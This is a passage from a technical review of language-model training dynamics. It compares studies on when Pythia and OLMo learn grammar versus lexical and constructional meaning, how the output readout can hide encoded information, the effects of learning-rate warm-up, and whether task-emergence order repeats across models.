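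This study also cannot show whether token-level features came before the broader ones. It counts a feature as present only if it is active on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). A feature for "century" would almost certainly be active too rarely to count, though one for "the" could meet the threshold.

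## Does meaning come after grammar? Three studies that measure meaning differently

Testing whether meaning comes after grammar requires measuring the two separately, which counts of token-level and concept-level features don't do. Three recent studies measure both at checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the model's representations of words match human judgements of similarity early in training (*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*). Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues concluded that models learn word forms well before meaning (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about phrases such as "let alone" (*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, 2026).

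| Study | Models | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Prince | Pythia-12B, OLMo-7B | Match with parts of speech and verb classes peaks at about 15% of training (45 billion tokens in Pythia) | Match with human ratings of word similarity settles within 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens in Pythia) |
| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | Pythia from 70M to 12B, GPT-2, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | In Pythia, preference for correct word forms starts before 100 million tokens and levels off at 1 to 10 billion | In Pythia, embeddings settle after 100 billion tokens |
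| Scivetti and colleagues | Pythia-12B and two smaller models | Accuracy on the form of "let alone" and similar phrases peaks early | Accuracy on their meaning rises above chance only after general grammar scores have levelled off |

All three studies include the same training run, so differences between models can't explain the conflict. The conflict comes mostly from what each study counts as meaning.

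### Similar words, similar embeddings

A model's input embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so any meaning it contains is lexical. Papadimitriou and Prince took the embeddings from 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B and checked whether words that people rate as similar have embeddings close together.

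They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose people rate "car" and "truck" as the most similar pair, then "car" and "road", then "car" and "poem", while the model swaps the first two. The rankings agree on two of the three comparisons, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

On SimLex, a set of 999 rated word pairs, the correlation came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of Pythia's training. The results were very similar in OLMo and in the output matrix. On another set of ratings, Pythia's final embeddings matched judgements of similarity (0.56), as between "car" and "truck", much better than judgements of relatedness (0.21), as between "car" and "road". The embeddings therefore mainly capture which words are alike, and much less which words belong to the same topic.

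Papadimitriou and Prince had no human ratings for grammar, so they constructed distances between words. In one version, the distance is 0 if two words share a part of speech and 1 if they don't. In Pythia, the match with these distances peaked early and then settled at a lower value, while in OLMo the match with parts of speech kept rising. The date for grammar marks a peak and the date for word meaning marks a plateau, so the dates don't establish which came first. They do show that the models learn word meaning before the end of training.

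The early date mostly describes common words, because the test included only single-token words. Common words also reached their final arrangement sooner. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting positions. After step 20,000, the embeddings that moved closest together mostly belonged to rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what these words mean, since a singular and its plural mean nearly the same thing, but one could equally call this late learning of grammar. Either way, the model kept learning about rare words long after the average had settled.

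### An embedding can move without changing its meaning

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured grammar through the models' output. They wrote 32 sentence openings and gave each a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "book covers". The models' preference for the correct continuations levelled off when these were about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones.

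The start of this preference, before 100 million tokens, is weaker evidence of grammar than the plateau. In Pythia, 100 million tokens is about step 48, when the model is still learning how common each word is. For individual items, the researchers date the start to when the probability of the correct form begins to rise. The probability could rise just because the model has learned that the word, or the full stop, is common. The model can also get some items right, such as "I am" against "I are", by knowing only which word pairs are common. Where word pairs favour the wrong form, the models could fail even after full training. All of them preferred "my" to "mine" after "This book is".

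To measure meaning, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each target word's embedding at every checkpoint and its embedding at the end of training. In Pythia, this similarity started to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They concluded that semantic competence starts and matures later than competence with word forms.

However, this calculation measures only how close a word's embedding is to its final position. It doesn't compare the word with other words, or with anything people know about its meaning. For example, suppose embeddings are arrows in a plane, with "cat" at 0°, "dog" at 20° and "lease" at 90°. If all three arrows turn by 60° during the rest of training, each word's similarity to its final embedding is cos 60° = 0.5 before the turn, which suggests that its meaning is far from settled. But the similarity between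 "cat" and "dog" is cos 20° = 0.94 before and after the turn. The relations between all three words stay the same, and the rest of the network can adjust to the turn.

Similarly, Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia-12B's embeddings were still changing substantially after step 20,000, although their match with human similarity ratings had already stabilized. Both studies show embeddings changing late in training, but they differ on whether the end of that change marks when the model learns meaning. Stecher and colleagues also found that lasting features changed direction while staying active on similar tokens.

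Grammar would also come late if settling were the test. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues applied the settling test to verbs, nouns and pronouns, including pairs such as "he" and "him" that differ only in grammar, and report a single late plateau for all of them. They compared an early behavioural date for grammar with a late settling date for meaning, so part of the gap comes from using two kinds of measurement.

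Their results for OLMo 3 are another reason for doubt. Its embeddings settled at about 2 trillion tokens, some twenty times later than Pythia's. OLMo 3's training run is also about twenty times as long, so embeddings in both models settled roughly a third of the way through. This would make sense if embeddings drift for a certain share of the run, regardless of what the model knows about meaning. The comparison is imperfect because word-form preferences also levelled off later in OLMo 3, at 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the models differ in design and training text.

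The study includes a more direct test of meaning, in which the model has to find one word that connects three others. For "rocking", "wheel" and "high", the answer is "chair". Pythia and OLMo 3 did poorly even at the end of training, often preferring words that repeat part of the question, such as "rock". The test therefore can't show when these models learn such connections.

### What "let alone" implies

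In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", the phrase "let alone" implies that the huge rock would be harder to lift. This is constructional meaning, the meaning that a grammatical pattern adds to the words in it. A model could learn what "tiny", "huge" and "rock" mean without learning what "let alone" implies.

Scivetti and colleagues tested four such phrases, "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", with about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each. To test form, they changed sentences in ways that are acceptable with "and" but not with "let alone". For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is acceptable, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not, because "let alone" needs a negation. The model passes if the change lowers the sentence's probability more with "let alone" than with "and".

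To test meaning, they followed the sentence with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same statement with "harder", and calculated

Δ = surprisal of the implausible statement − surprisal of the plausible one

A model that has learned about rocks but not about "let alone" should also assign "harder" a higher surprisal. They therefore calculated Δ again with "or" in place of "let alone", and counted an item as correct only if Δ was larger with "let alone". Suppose the two statements have surprisals of 12 and 10 bits after "or", and 13 and 9.5 bits after "let alone". Δ is 2 bits with "or" and 3.5 bits with "let alone", so the item is correct. If the phrase had no effect on the model's predictions, Δ would be 2 bits in both cases.

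They ran these tests on 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy on form peaked much earlier than accuracy on meaning. By the end of training, the model scored about 96% on both. It also learned to follow "let alone" in sentences that contradict common sense. For example, "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Accuracy on these items was lower but followed a similar path, so the model probably wasn't relying only on common sense.

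This is the best evidence among the three studies that a kind of meaning comes after grammar, because it tests the form and the meaning of the same phrases through the model's output. But the study also contains evidence against a general rule that meaning comes later. Scivetti and colleagues tracked scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, and on COMPS, which tests what models know about the properties of things that nouns refer to. Both scores levelled off well before accuracy on the meaning of the phrases rose above chance. Pythia-12B therefore learned some word meaning early, as it did grammar, and learned constructional meaning later.

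The tests of form may also be easier. To reject "let alone I couldn't lift a huge one", a model needs to know little more than which words tend to follow "let alone". The test of meaning requires the model to compare two things on a scale and use the result in the next sentence. Even Pythia-70M scored 95.7% on form, though it was at chance on meaning (51.1%). The researchers acknowledge that their two sets of tests differ in kind, and that better tests might find constructional meaning earlier in training. A fairer comparison would include a grammatical rule that also depends on information from the previous sentence.

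From one checkpoint to the next, gains on the meaning of the phrases had a correlation of 0.48 with gains on questions about physical relations, but a negligible correlation with gains on BLiMP or on the form of the same phrases. The model may need to know more about the physical world before it can learn what "let alone" implies, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

### The content of whole sentences

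*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* comes closest to measuring abstract meaning, which differently worded sentences can share. It measures how much of a sentence's activations in Pythia-6.9B can be explained by average activations that represent its syntax or its meaning. The syntactic part increases greatly at step 512, after about 1.1 billion tokens, while the semantic part grows gradually later, in the middle layers.

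This agrees with the common account, but the method favours syntax. Before measuring the semantic part, the researchers remove whatever overlaps with the syntactic part. Suppose syntax and meaning each explain 40% of the activations, including 20% that both explain. Syntax then keeps its full 40%, and meaning is left with 20%. If most of the early information about meaning overlaps with syntax, the semantic part will seem to develop later than it does. Removing the overlap from the syntactic part instead would show how much the order depends on this choice.

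*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found the opposite order for verbs. In models trained on speech to children, adult conversation or written text, accuracy on verb meaning rose steadily during the first pass through the training text, while accuracy on syntax stayed near chance. After that pass, the models trained on speech to children scored almost 80% on meaning and less than 60% on syntax. In the models trained on written text, syntax had largely caught up some time after the third pass. The researchers note that the result depends on how they measured syntax, but it shows that a study can find meaning first if it tests verb meanings and uses a demanding enough grammar test.

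### Why strong patterns come first

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a mathematical account of training to argue that models learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. They use "semantic" in a broad sense that includes grammar, so their theory does not separate meaning from syntax.

They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it doesn't. They subtract each column's average, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into independent patterns. Each pattern links certain words to certain contexts, and its strength, or singular value, measures how much of the table it accounts for.

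One of their datasets consists of sentences such as "The organism that has feathers is eagle". The strongest pattern in the dataset separates animals from plants, and the next mostly separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences distinguished animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

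To explain this, they use a simplified model that can assign any list of numbers to each word and each context. It scores a word in a context by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This model is equivalent to a neural network with two linear layers. If the starting values line up with the patterns in the table, the model learns each pattern independently of the others.

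Take a single pattern of strength s. The model represents it by a number w on the word side and a number h on the context side, and training has to make their product equal to s. The error is ½(s − wh)², and reducing it in very small steps gives

dw/dt = h(s − wh) and dh/dt = w(s − wh)

If w and h start equal, they stay equal. Writing x for their product, we get

dx/dt = 2x(s − x)

Learning is slow at first because x is small, and slow at the end because s − x is small. If x starts at a, the solution is

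x(t) = s / (1 + (s/a − 1) · e^(−2st))

The pattern reaches half its final size when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

t = ln(s/a − 1) / (2s)

With a = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes ln(399)/8 = 0.75 units of time, and one of strength 1 takes ln(99)/2 = 2.30. Both patterns start to grow at t = 0, but at t = 0.75 the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final size. If we used a detection threshold of 10%, we would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't started to learn it.

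### Strength is not linguistic level

In these formulas, s could be the strength of a grammatical pattern or a semantic one, because the derivation doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis work out a case where the patterns differ only in how common the words are. Each context has only one possible next word. Half of the words follow R contexts each, and the other half follow one each. With R = 16, the strengths and learning times are as follows.

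| What the pattern distinguishes | Strength | Time to half its final size | Share learned at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words from each other | √R = 4 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Common words from rare words | √((R + 1)/2) = 2.92 | 0.97 | 21% |
| Rare words from each other | 1 | 2.30 | 4% |

The researchers then gave the contexts of common words less weight during training, so that all the distinctions had equally strong support. The model now learned them all at the same time, both in theory and in the simulation. In this setting, the order of learning depends on how strongly the training data support each distinction, and changing the weights removes that order without changing what the model has to learn.

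Whether a model learns a semantic or a grammatical distinction first should therefore depend on the text. In the sentences about organisms, the grammar never varies, so the strongest pattern is semantic. In simple children's stories, the two strongest patterns combined pick out verbs, and the third separates past from present tense. The theory predicts that a model trained on those stories would learn the tense distinction early.

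The theory could also help explain the results for "let alone". The phrase occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, so it appears roughly 6,000 times in the first 1,000 training steps. Frequency alone can't explain why form comes before meaning, because every occurrence contains both. But the form affects which words can come next every time the phrase appears, whereas the meaning matters only when the rest of the text depends on which thing is harder, larger or better, so the form should produce a stronger pattern. This extension of the theory is plausible, but nobody has calculated the two strengths.

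The same reasoning could also explain why models learn common words early. Words such as "car" and "truck" appear in many of the same contexts, so the training text provides plenty of evidence that they are alike, whereas far fewer contexts show that "qubit" is like "qubits".

### Where the linear model may fail

The exact solution relies on a squared error, while language models train on the log-probability of the next token. With that log-probability objective, the strengths in Zhao and Thrampoulidis' simulations grew without limit but kept the same order. Random starting values gave similar results to the specially chosen ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec, an older method that learns one list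 of numbers per word. Their models also learned one group of directions at a time, and the researchers could calculate how this happened from the statistics of the text and the training settings.

Other assumptions are harder to justify for a model like Pythia. The theory requires embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Pythia-12B's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but its embeddings have only 5,120 dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect that such a model would learn only the strongest patterns, and a small simulation supports this, but they haven't proved it. The table also records only whether a word ever follows a context, so common and rare continuations count the same.

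It is also hard to use the theory to work out when a model learns a particular feature, because single patterns in ordinary text rarely correspond to anything a linguist would name. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven patterns to find groups such as past-tense verbs or months. The strength of one pattern is therefore not enough to work out when a model learns "plural subject" or "animal".

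Long contexts are a more basic problem because most occur only once in the training text. Each of these has a single next word, so two contexts with similar meanings may have no next word in common, and the table then contains no evidence that they are alike. *Beyond Co-occurence* tests this case with artificial data in which inputs share attributes, such as colour, but each has a unique label. The network still grouped inputs by shared attributes early in training, so something other than shared next words must have produced the grouping. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that models also train on the shorter contexts inside each long one, which do share next words. That may be enough to group contexts by meaning in real text, but it can't explain the result with unique labels.

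Finally, the linear model learns every pattern independently, so no pattern can be a prerequisite for another. In real networks, some are. Induction heads, for example, usually depend on a head in an earlier layer. The meaning of "let alone" may be similar if a model first has to represent the scale from "tiny" to "huge". Training a model on text with many more sentences whose continuation depends on what "let alone" implies would test this. If the lag between learning the form and learning the meaning shrank to almost nothing, a weak signal would be the likely cause. If the model still learned the meaning only after learning about sizes and weights, the order would reflect a dependency that the linear model leaves out.

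## When the output layer hides what the model already encodes

Accuracy on BLiMP, closeness to an n-gram model and the tests of "let alone" all rely on the probabilities a model assigns to words. The model computes these with its readout, which has one row of weights per token. Like the rest of the network, the readout is random before training, so a model could encode a distinction before its readout can express it. Tests based on the output would then give too late a date for when the model learned the distinction. He et al. found such a gap for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, but it is short for simple sentences, and the readout only partly explains it.

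### One hidden state, two answers

A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the last hidden state h and the token's row w in the output matrix. Because the logit depends on both h and w, the same hidden state can favour different tokens when the output matrix changes. For example, Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" can favour "is" with the output matrix from that step and "are" with the final one.

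Between two checkpoints, a logit changes by

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term is the effect of changing only the hidden state, the second is the effect of changing only the readout, and the third is nonzero only if both change. The formula also works for the preference between two tokens if w is the difference between their rows.

In an invented example with two-number hidden states, the first number is 3 after every prompt, and the second is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. In the output layer, the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (−1, 1), so the preference for "are" is −3 + 1 = −2 after a plural subject and −3 − 1 = −4 after a singular one. The model predicts "is" both times and is right half the time, even though the second number perfectly separates plural from singular. Later in training, the plural state becomes (3, 3) and the row difference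 becomes (0, 2), so the preference for "are" after a plural subject rises from −2 to 6.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0, 2) · (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Readout | (3, 1) · (1, 1) | 4 |
| Both together | (0, 2) · (1, 1) | 2 |

The output shows only the total of 8. To isolate the readout's contribution, He and colleagues keep the hidden state fixed and swap in the readout from another checkpoint. On 320 simple agreement prompts, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored the right verb above the wrong one 80% of the time with its own readout and 92.5% of the time with the final readout. "The keys to the cabinet" is therefore among the minority of prompts that the model still got wrong.

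The improvement also depends on how the two checkpoints' coordinates are aligned. Rotating all the hidden states and readout rows together changes no logit, so the same coordinates can mean different things at two checkpoints. When the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, its accuracy fell to 56.6%. The swap shows that the answer depends on the readout, but the final readout isn't a neutral way to measure what an early hidden state contains.

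Swapping readouts gave steadier results for next-token prediction on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512, and intermediate readouts remained the best choice after rotation. But only 2.3% of these predictions were in English, the main language of Pythia's training text. For English, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The readout therefore lagged much more in languages that were rare in the training text.

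### Subject number before the right verb

He et al. trained probes to predict from the last hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural, then tested them on nouns not used in training. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens or on random numbers stayed near chance on the simple prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and example prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, end |
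|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

At step 512, the model already encoded the information, but its output was no better than guessing. The output for the first two kinds of prompt had improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

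An immature readout can't be the whole cause. He and colleagues also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states, but even the best one stayed at chance on these two kinds of prompt. The hidden states apparently encoded number along a direction that none of these readouts used to separate the two verb forms, so the states had to change as well.

By step 1,000, the readout had begun to line up with what the hidden states encoded. Eight readout features accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb. Removing the corresponding directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states shortened them by at most 1%, but lowered accuracy with the model's own step-1,000 readout from 78% to 50%.

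It is less clear that the probes detected *subjects*. The subject is always the second word of these prompts, so a probe could succeed if the hidden state recorded only whether the second word was plural. In "The author that admires the senators", the verb "admires" also indicates that the subject is singular. The probes show that information about number had reached the end of the prompt by step 512, but they don't establish that the model had a syntactic feature for plural subjects.

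The gap does not appear in every test of grammar either. For reflexive pronouns, as in "Katherine can't help herself", the accuracy of a probe for gender in Pythia-6.9B rose from 63% at step 512 to 85% at step 2,000. The model's output accuracy rose from 48% to 90% on a slightly larger set of reflexives, so the two improved together.

The evidence from indirect objects is weak for another reason. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the correct next word is "Jane". A probe could identify whether the recipient was the first or second name long before the model's output was reliable. But the probe was already 92% accurate on the untrained Pythia-6.9B, so most of the early gap between probe and output can't come from anything the model learned. The output reached 100% accuracy by the end of training, and the gap also closed in Pythia-1B.

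Number comparison has the same problem, and the gap between probe and output never closes. For "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe's accuracy on Pythia-6.9B started at 86% and ended at 100%, while the output's ended at 63%. In Pythia-1B the final gap was 55 points. But the probe's training and test prompts used the same numbers in different pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each number and make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other.

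### The readout reorganises

He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints. Each feature is a direction along which the rows for a group of tokens move. Fitting the crosscoder requires only the weights, not text. They combined six measures of change into a score that is high when several kinds of change happen at once. The measures include how much decoder norms grow or shrink and how far directions turn.

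In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this score was highest between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. Of the 21 dictionaries the researchers fitted to these models, 20 gave the same window. Shifting the six measures in time relative to each other rarely produced such a strong peak (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). The window's narrowness isn't a finding, because the researchers gave every candidate window the same width on a logarithmic scale, and only two of their checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside this one. By simpler measures of movement, the largest change came a little earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

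The rows begin to reflect word categories at about the same time. WordNet, a lexical database, sorts words into broad categories such as nouns for animals. For each of 35 categories, the researchers trained probes to separate the category's tokens from all other tokens by their rows. A probe's score is the average of the percentage of category tokens it accepted and the percentage of other tokens it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. By step 1,000, all 35 categories had passed the threshold for being decodable, 19 of them first at step 256. In Pythia-1B, the median category passed at step 512.

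This is consistent with the early structure that Papadimitriou and Prince found in vocabulary embeddings. It also suggests that some lexical semantics is present before the output shows agreement. The controls covered token frequency, length and capitalisation, but not part of speech. If a probe for animals accepted all nouns and nothing else, and 30% of the non-animal tokens were nouns, it would score (100 + 70)/2 = 85% without any information about animals. Testing animals only against other nouns would show how much of the early rise reflects meaning.

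The evidence for a distinct window is weaker in OLMo-2-7B. Its score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not clearly higher than those in the shifted data (p = 0.12). The window covers 1 to 3% of the main training stage, a fairly similar share to Pythia's. It runs from roughly 40 to 120 billion training tokens, compared with 1.1 to 3.4 billion in Pythia.

Most of OLMo's readout features also grow late, but many in the two smaller Pythia models peak early and fade. Checkpoint choice may explain part of this difference, because OLMo's first public checkpoint is at step 150. When He and colleagues fitted a new Pythia-1B dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share of features that faded early fell from 24% to 0.02%.

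### Changing the readout's learning rate

To find out what determines the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained four Pythia-style models, each with 31 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. The fourth used the normal rate but had a shorter warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate climbs to its peak, cut from 1,430 steps to 715.

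| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step of greatest change in decoder norms | Gap between probe and output closes by | Final loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4× | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |
| 1×, half the warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.35 |

A faster readout developed earlier. At step 128, the 4× model's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the 1× model's and 2.08 nats lower than the 0.25× model's, but by the end all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing these training recipes at step 128 would therefore have greatly overstated the final difference between them.

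In the 0.25× model, replacing the step-256 readout with the step-512 one lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats. No swap helped in the 4× model, and at the normal rate no swap lowered the loss by more than 0.05 nats. The readout's lag was therefore serious only when the researchers slowed the readout down.

They trained each model only once. The regular shift across a sixteenfold range of learning rates is unlikely to be chance, but small differences between single runs could be. The probe used to measure the gap in the table predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, which is much simpler than agreement. The readout holds about 42% of the weights in these models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be different in larger models.

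### Which dates are at risk?

Dates that researchers took from model outputs in roughly the first 2,000 Pythia steps are the most likely to be too late. The n-gram phases are an example, because Michaelov and colleagues measured only output probabilities. A model whose predictions follow word frequency could already encode more about the context in its hidden states. For English, swaps produced only small gains, which suggests that later readouts could not have extracted much more, at least in Pythia-1B.

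Chen and colleagues' dates for BERT's gains on BLiMP may have the same problem. Part of the delay between the formation of syntactic attention heads and the rise in grammar scores could come from BERT's output layer, which nobody has tested in this way. Their causal result would still hold, since suppressing the attention structure lowered the scores.

In the agreement study by Bayazit and colleagues, the decoder norms come from middle-layer activations and don't depend on the readout, but the indirect effects do, because they are changes in the log-probabilities of verbs. The first Pythia-1B checkpoint in their three-way comparison is at about step 512, where He and colleagues found number information that the output barely used. A feature with little indirect effect at that checkpoint may therefore already have been present.

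Probes on hidden states, dictionaries fitted to middle layers and measurements of attention all avoid the problem, because none of them reads the model through its readout. They can still be affected indirectly. For each prediction, training pushes the last hidden state against the gradient

∂L/∂h = Σ_v (p_v − y_v) · w_v

where p_v is the probability of token v, and y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The rows w_v determine the direction of this push, so a slow readout might delay the features themselves as well as their expression. The checkpoints of the 31M models are public, so researchers could test this by fitting crosscoders to a middle layer in each run.

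For most later dates, the delay is too short to matter. A lag of one checkpoint near step 1,000 can't explain why one feature peaks at step 10,000 and another at step 100,000. The delay can matter for harder constructions. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", Pythia-6.9B's output reached only 75% by the end of training, although a probe reached 100%, so a behavioural test could date this knowledge far too late or miss it.

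### Is the turning point a product of the learning-rate schedule?

Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ends at step 1,430, while the readout is reorganising and soon after the turning point Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. Features might form near step 1,000 partly because the updates have become large enough by then, not only because the model has finished learning simpler statistics.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found another change that coincides with warm-up. They measured how many directions a model's hidden states effectively use:

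effective number = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal shares give 4, while one with 97% and three with 1% each give 1.18. In Pythia and OLMo 2, this number fell quickly while the learning rate was increasing, rose as the models' predictions came to match n-gram statistics, and later fell again. The same phases appeared in intermediate layers, so early reorganisation isn't confined to the readout.

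*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also reports large early changes in hidden states. The average cosine similarity between OLMo-2-7B's last-layer states fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. When states are as similar as they were at step 150, the differences that a probe needs are small compared with what the states have in common, which is much like the constant 3 in the invented example. But these observations show only that the changes happen at about the same time as warm-up, not that warm-up causes them.

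The 31M model with half the warm-up is a more direct test. Its readout dates didn't move, but its checkpoints are too far apart to rule out a shift. During a linear warm-up of W steps, the learning rates up to step t add up to roughly t²/(2W) times the peak rate. If a change happens once this sum reaches a certain value, halving W moves the change earlier by a factor of √2, for example from step 1,000 to step 707. Both steps lie between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,024, so the recorded date would be the same. The normal run's date is also uncertain, since its decoder norms changed almost equally at steps 1,024 and 2,048, and one of three dictionaries gave the later date.

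The shorter warm-up did narrow the early gap between probe and output. It also cut the share of readout features that persisted throughout training from 40% to 1%, although which features count as persistent is sensitive to the thresholds used.

Other studies include parts of the design a better test would need. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continues training from different Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints at one fixed learning rate, so that the comparison doesn't depend on where each checkpoint fell in the original schedule. This can't undo the schedule's influence on features the checkpoints already contain. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) varies warm-up length and peak learning rate in Llama-style models, but it measures validation loss, not when features appear.

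Fitting middle-layer crosscoders to runs like these, with checkpoints about every 50 steps, would show whether the turning point follows the end of warm-up. Comparing the runs at equal loss as well as at equal steps would also help. If features always began to form at the same loss, the schedule would affect how fast the model reaches the turning point but would not cause it.

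## Does the order repeat across sizes, seeds and model families?

By changing a learning rate, He and colleagues shifted when readout features appeared, so the timing in one training run may not hold for another, but the order could still be the same. For example, one model might learn agreement at 2 billion tokens and "let alone" at 20 billion, while another learns them in the same order at 20 billion and 200 billion.

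Comparisons of many models find that they learn tasks in a broadly similar order, but part of this agreement comes from tasks that are easy or impossible for every model. Most of the evidence concerns tasks and grammar scores, and there is little on individual features.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* makes the broadest comparison. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a random string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French, and naming the capital of Afghanistan. They also chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Only an exact answer counts as correct, and a task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%.

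The study describes nine models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The main results table includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, are the same size, but Crystal's training text contains much more computer code.

Copying and simple coreference emerge first in all the models. Changes between upper and lower case come next, followed by changes of word form, translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The study is more useful for testing whether an order repeats than for testing whether syntax precedes meaning. Translation may emerge after changes of word form because it requires a second language, which may be rare in the training text, rather than because it depends on meaning. Simple coreference, which researchers usually call semantic, is among the earliest tasks. The checkpoints are also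 too far apart to capture the period in which most of Pythia's features begin to form.

### How much agreement is a correlation of 0.81?

To compare two models, the researchers rank the tasks by emergence date in each and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. If one model learns five tasks in the order 1-2-3-4-5 and another in the order 1-3-2-4-5, two tasks differ by one rank each. Σd² is then 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0.

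The correlation averages 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models. It ranges from 0.64, between Pythia-410M and OLMo-2-13B, to 0.93. All 45 correlations are far higher than unrelated orders would produce.

But two models can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the tasks in the middle of the order. Suppose two models learn ten tasks, of which three are very easy and three very hard. Both models learn the easy ones first and the hard ones last, in the same order, but they learn the other four in opposite orders. The rank differences for those four are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and Spearman's ρ is still 0.88.

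Tasks that a model never learns can have a similar effect, because the researchers rank them as tied for last. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training. If two models both failed to learn the same 12 of 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation between their orders would average about 0.34. With 30 unlearned tasks, it would be about 0.69.

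Shared failures probably don't explain everything, however. The researchers repeated the analysis for the original nine models with other definitions of emergence.

| A task emerges when accuracy first | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Reaches half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
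| Reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

A 50% threshold should leave fewer tasks unlearned than an 80% one. If shared failures produced most of the agreement, the correlation should be lower at 50%, but it is slightly higher.

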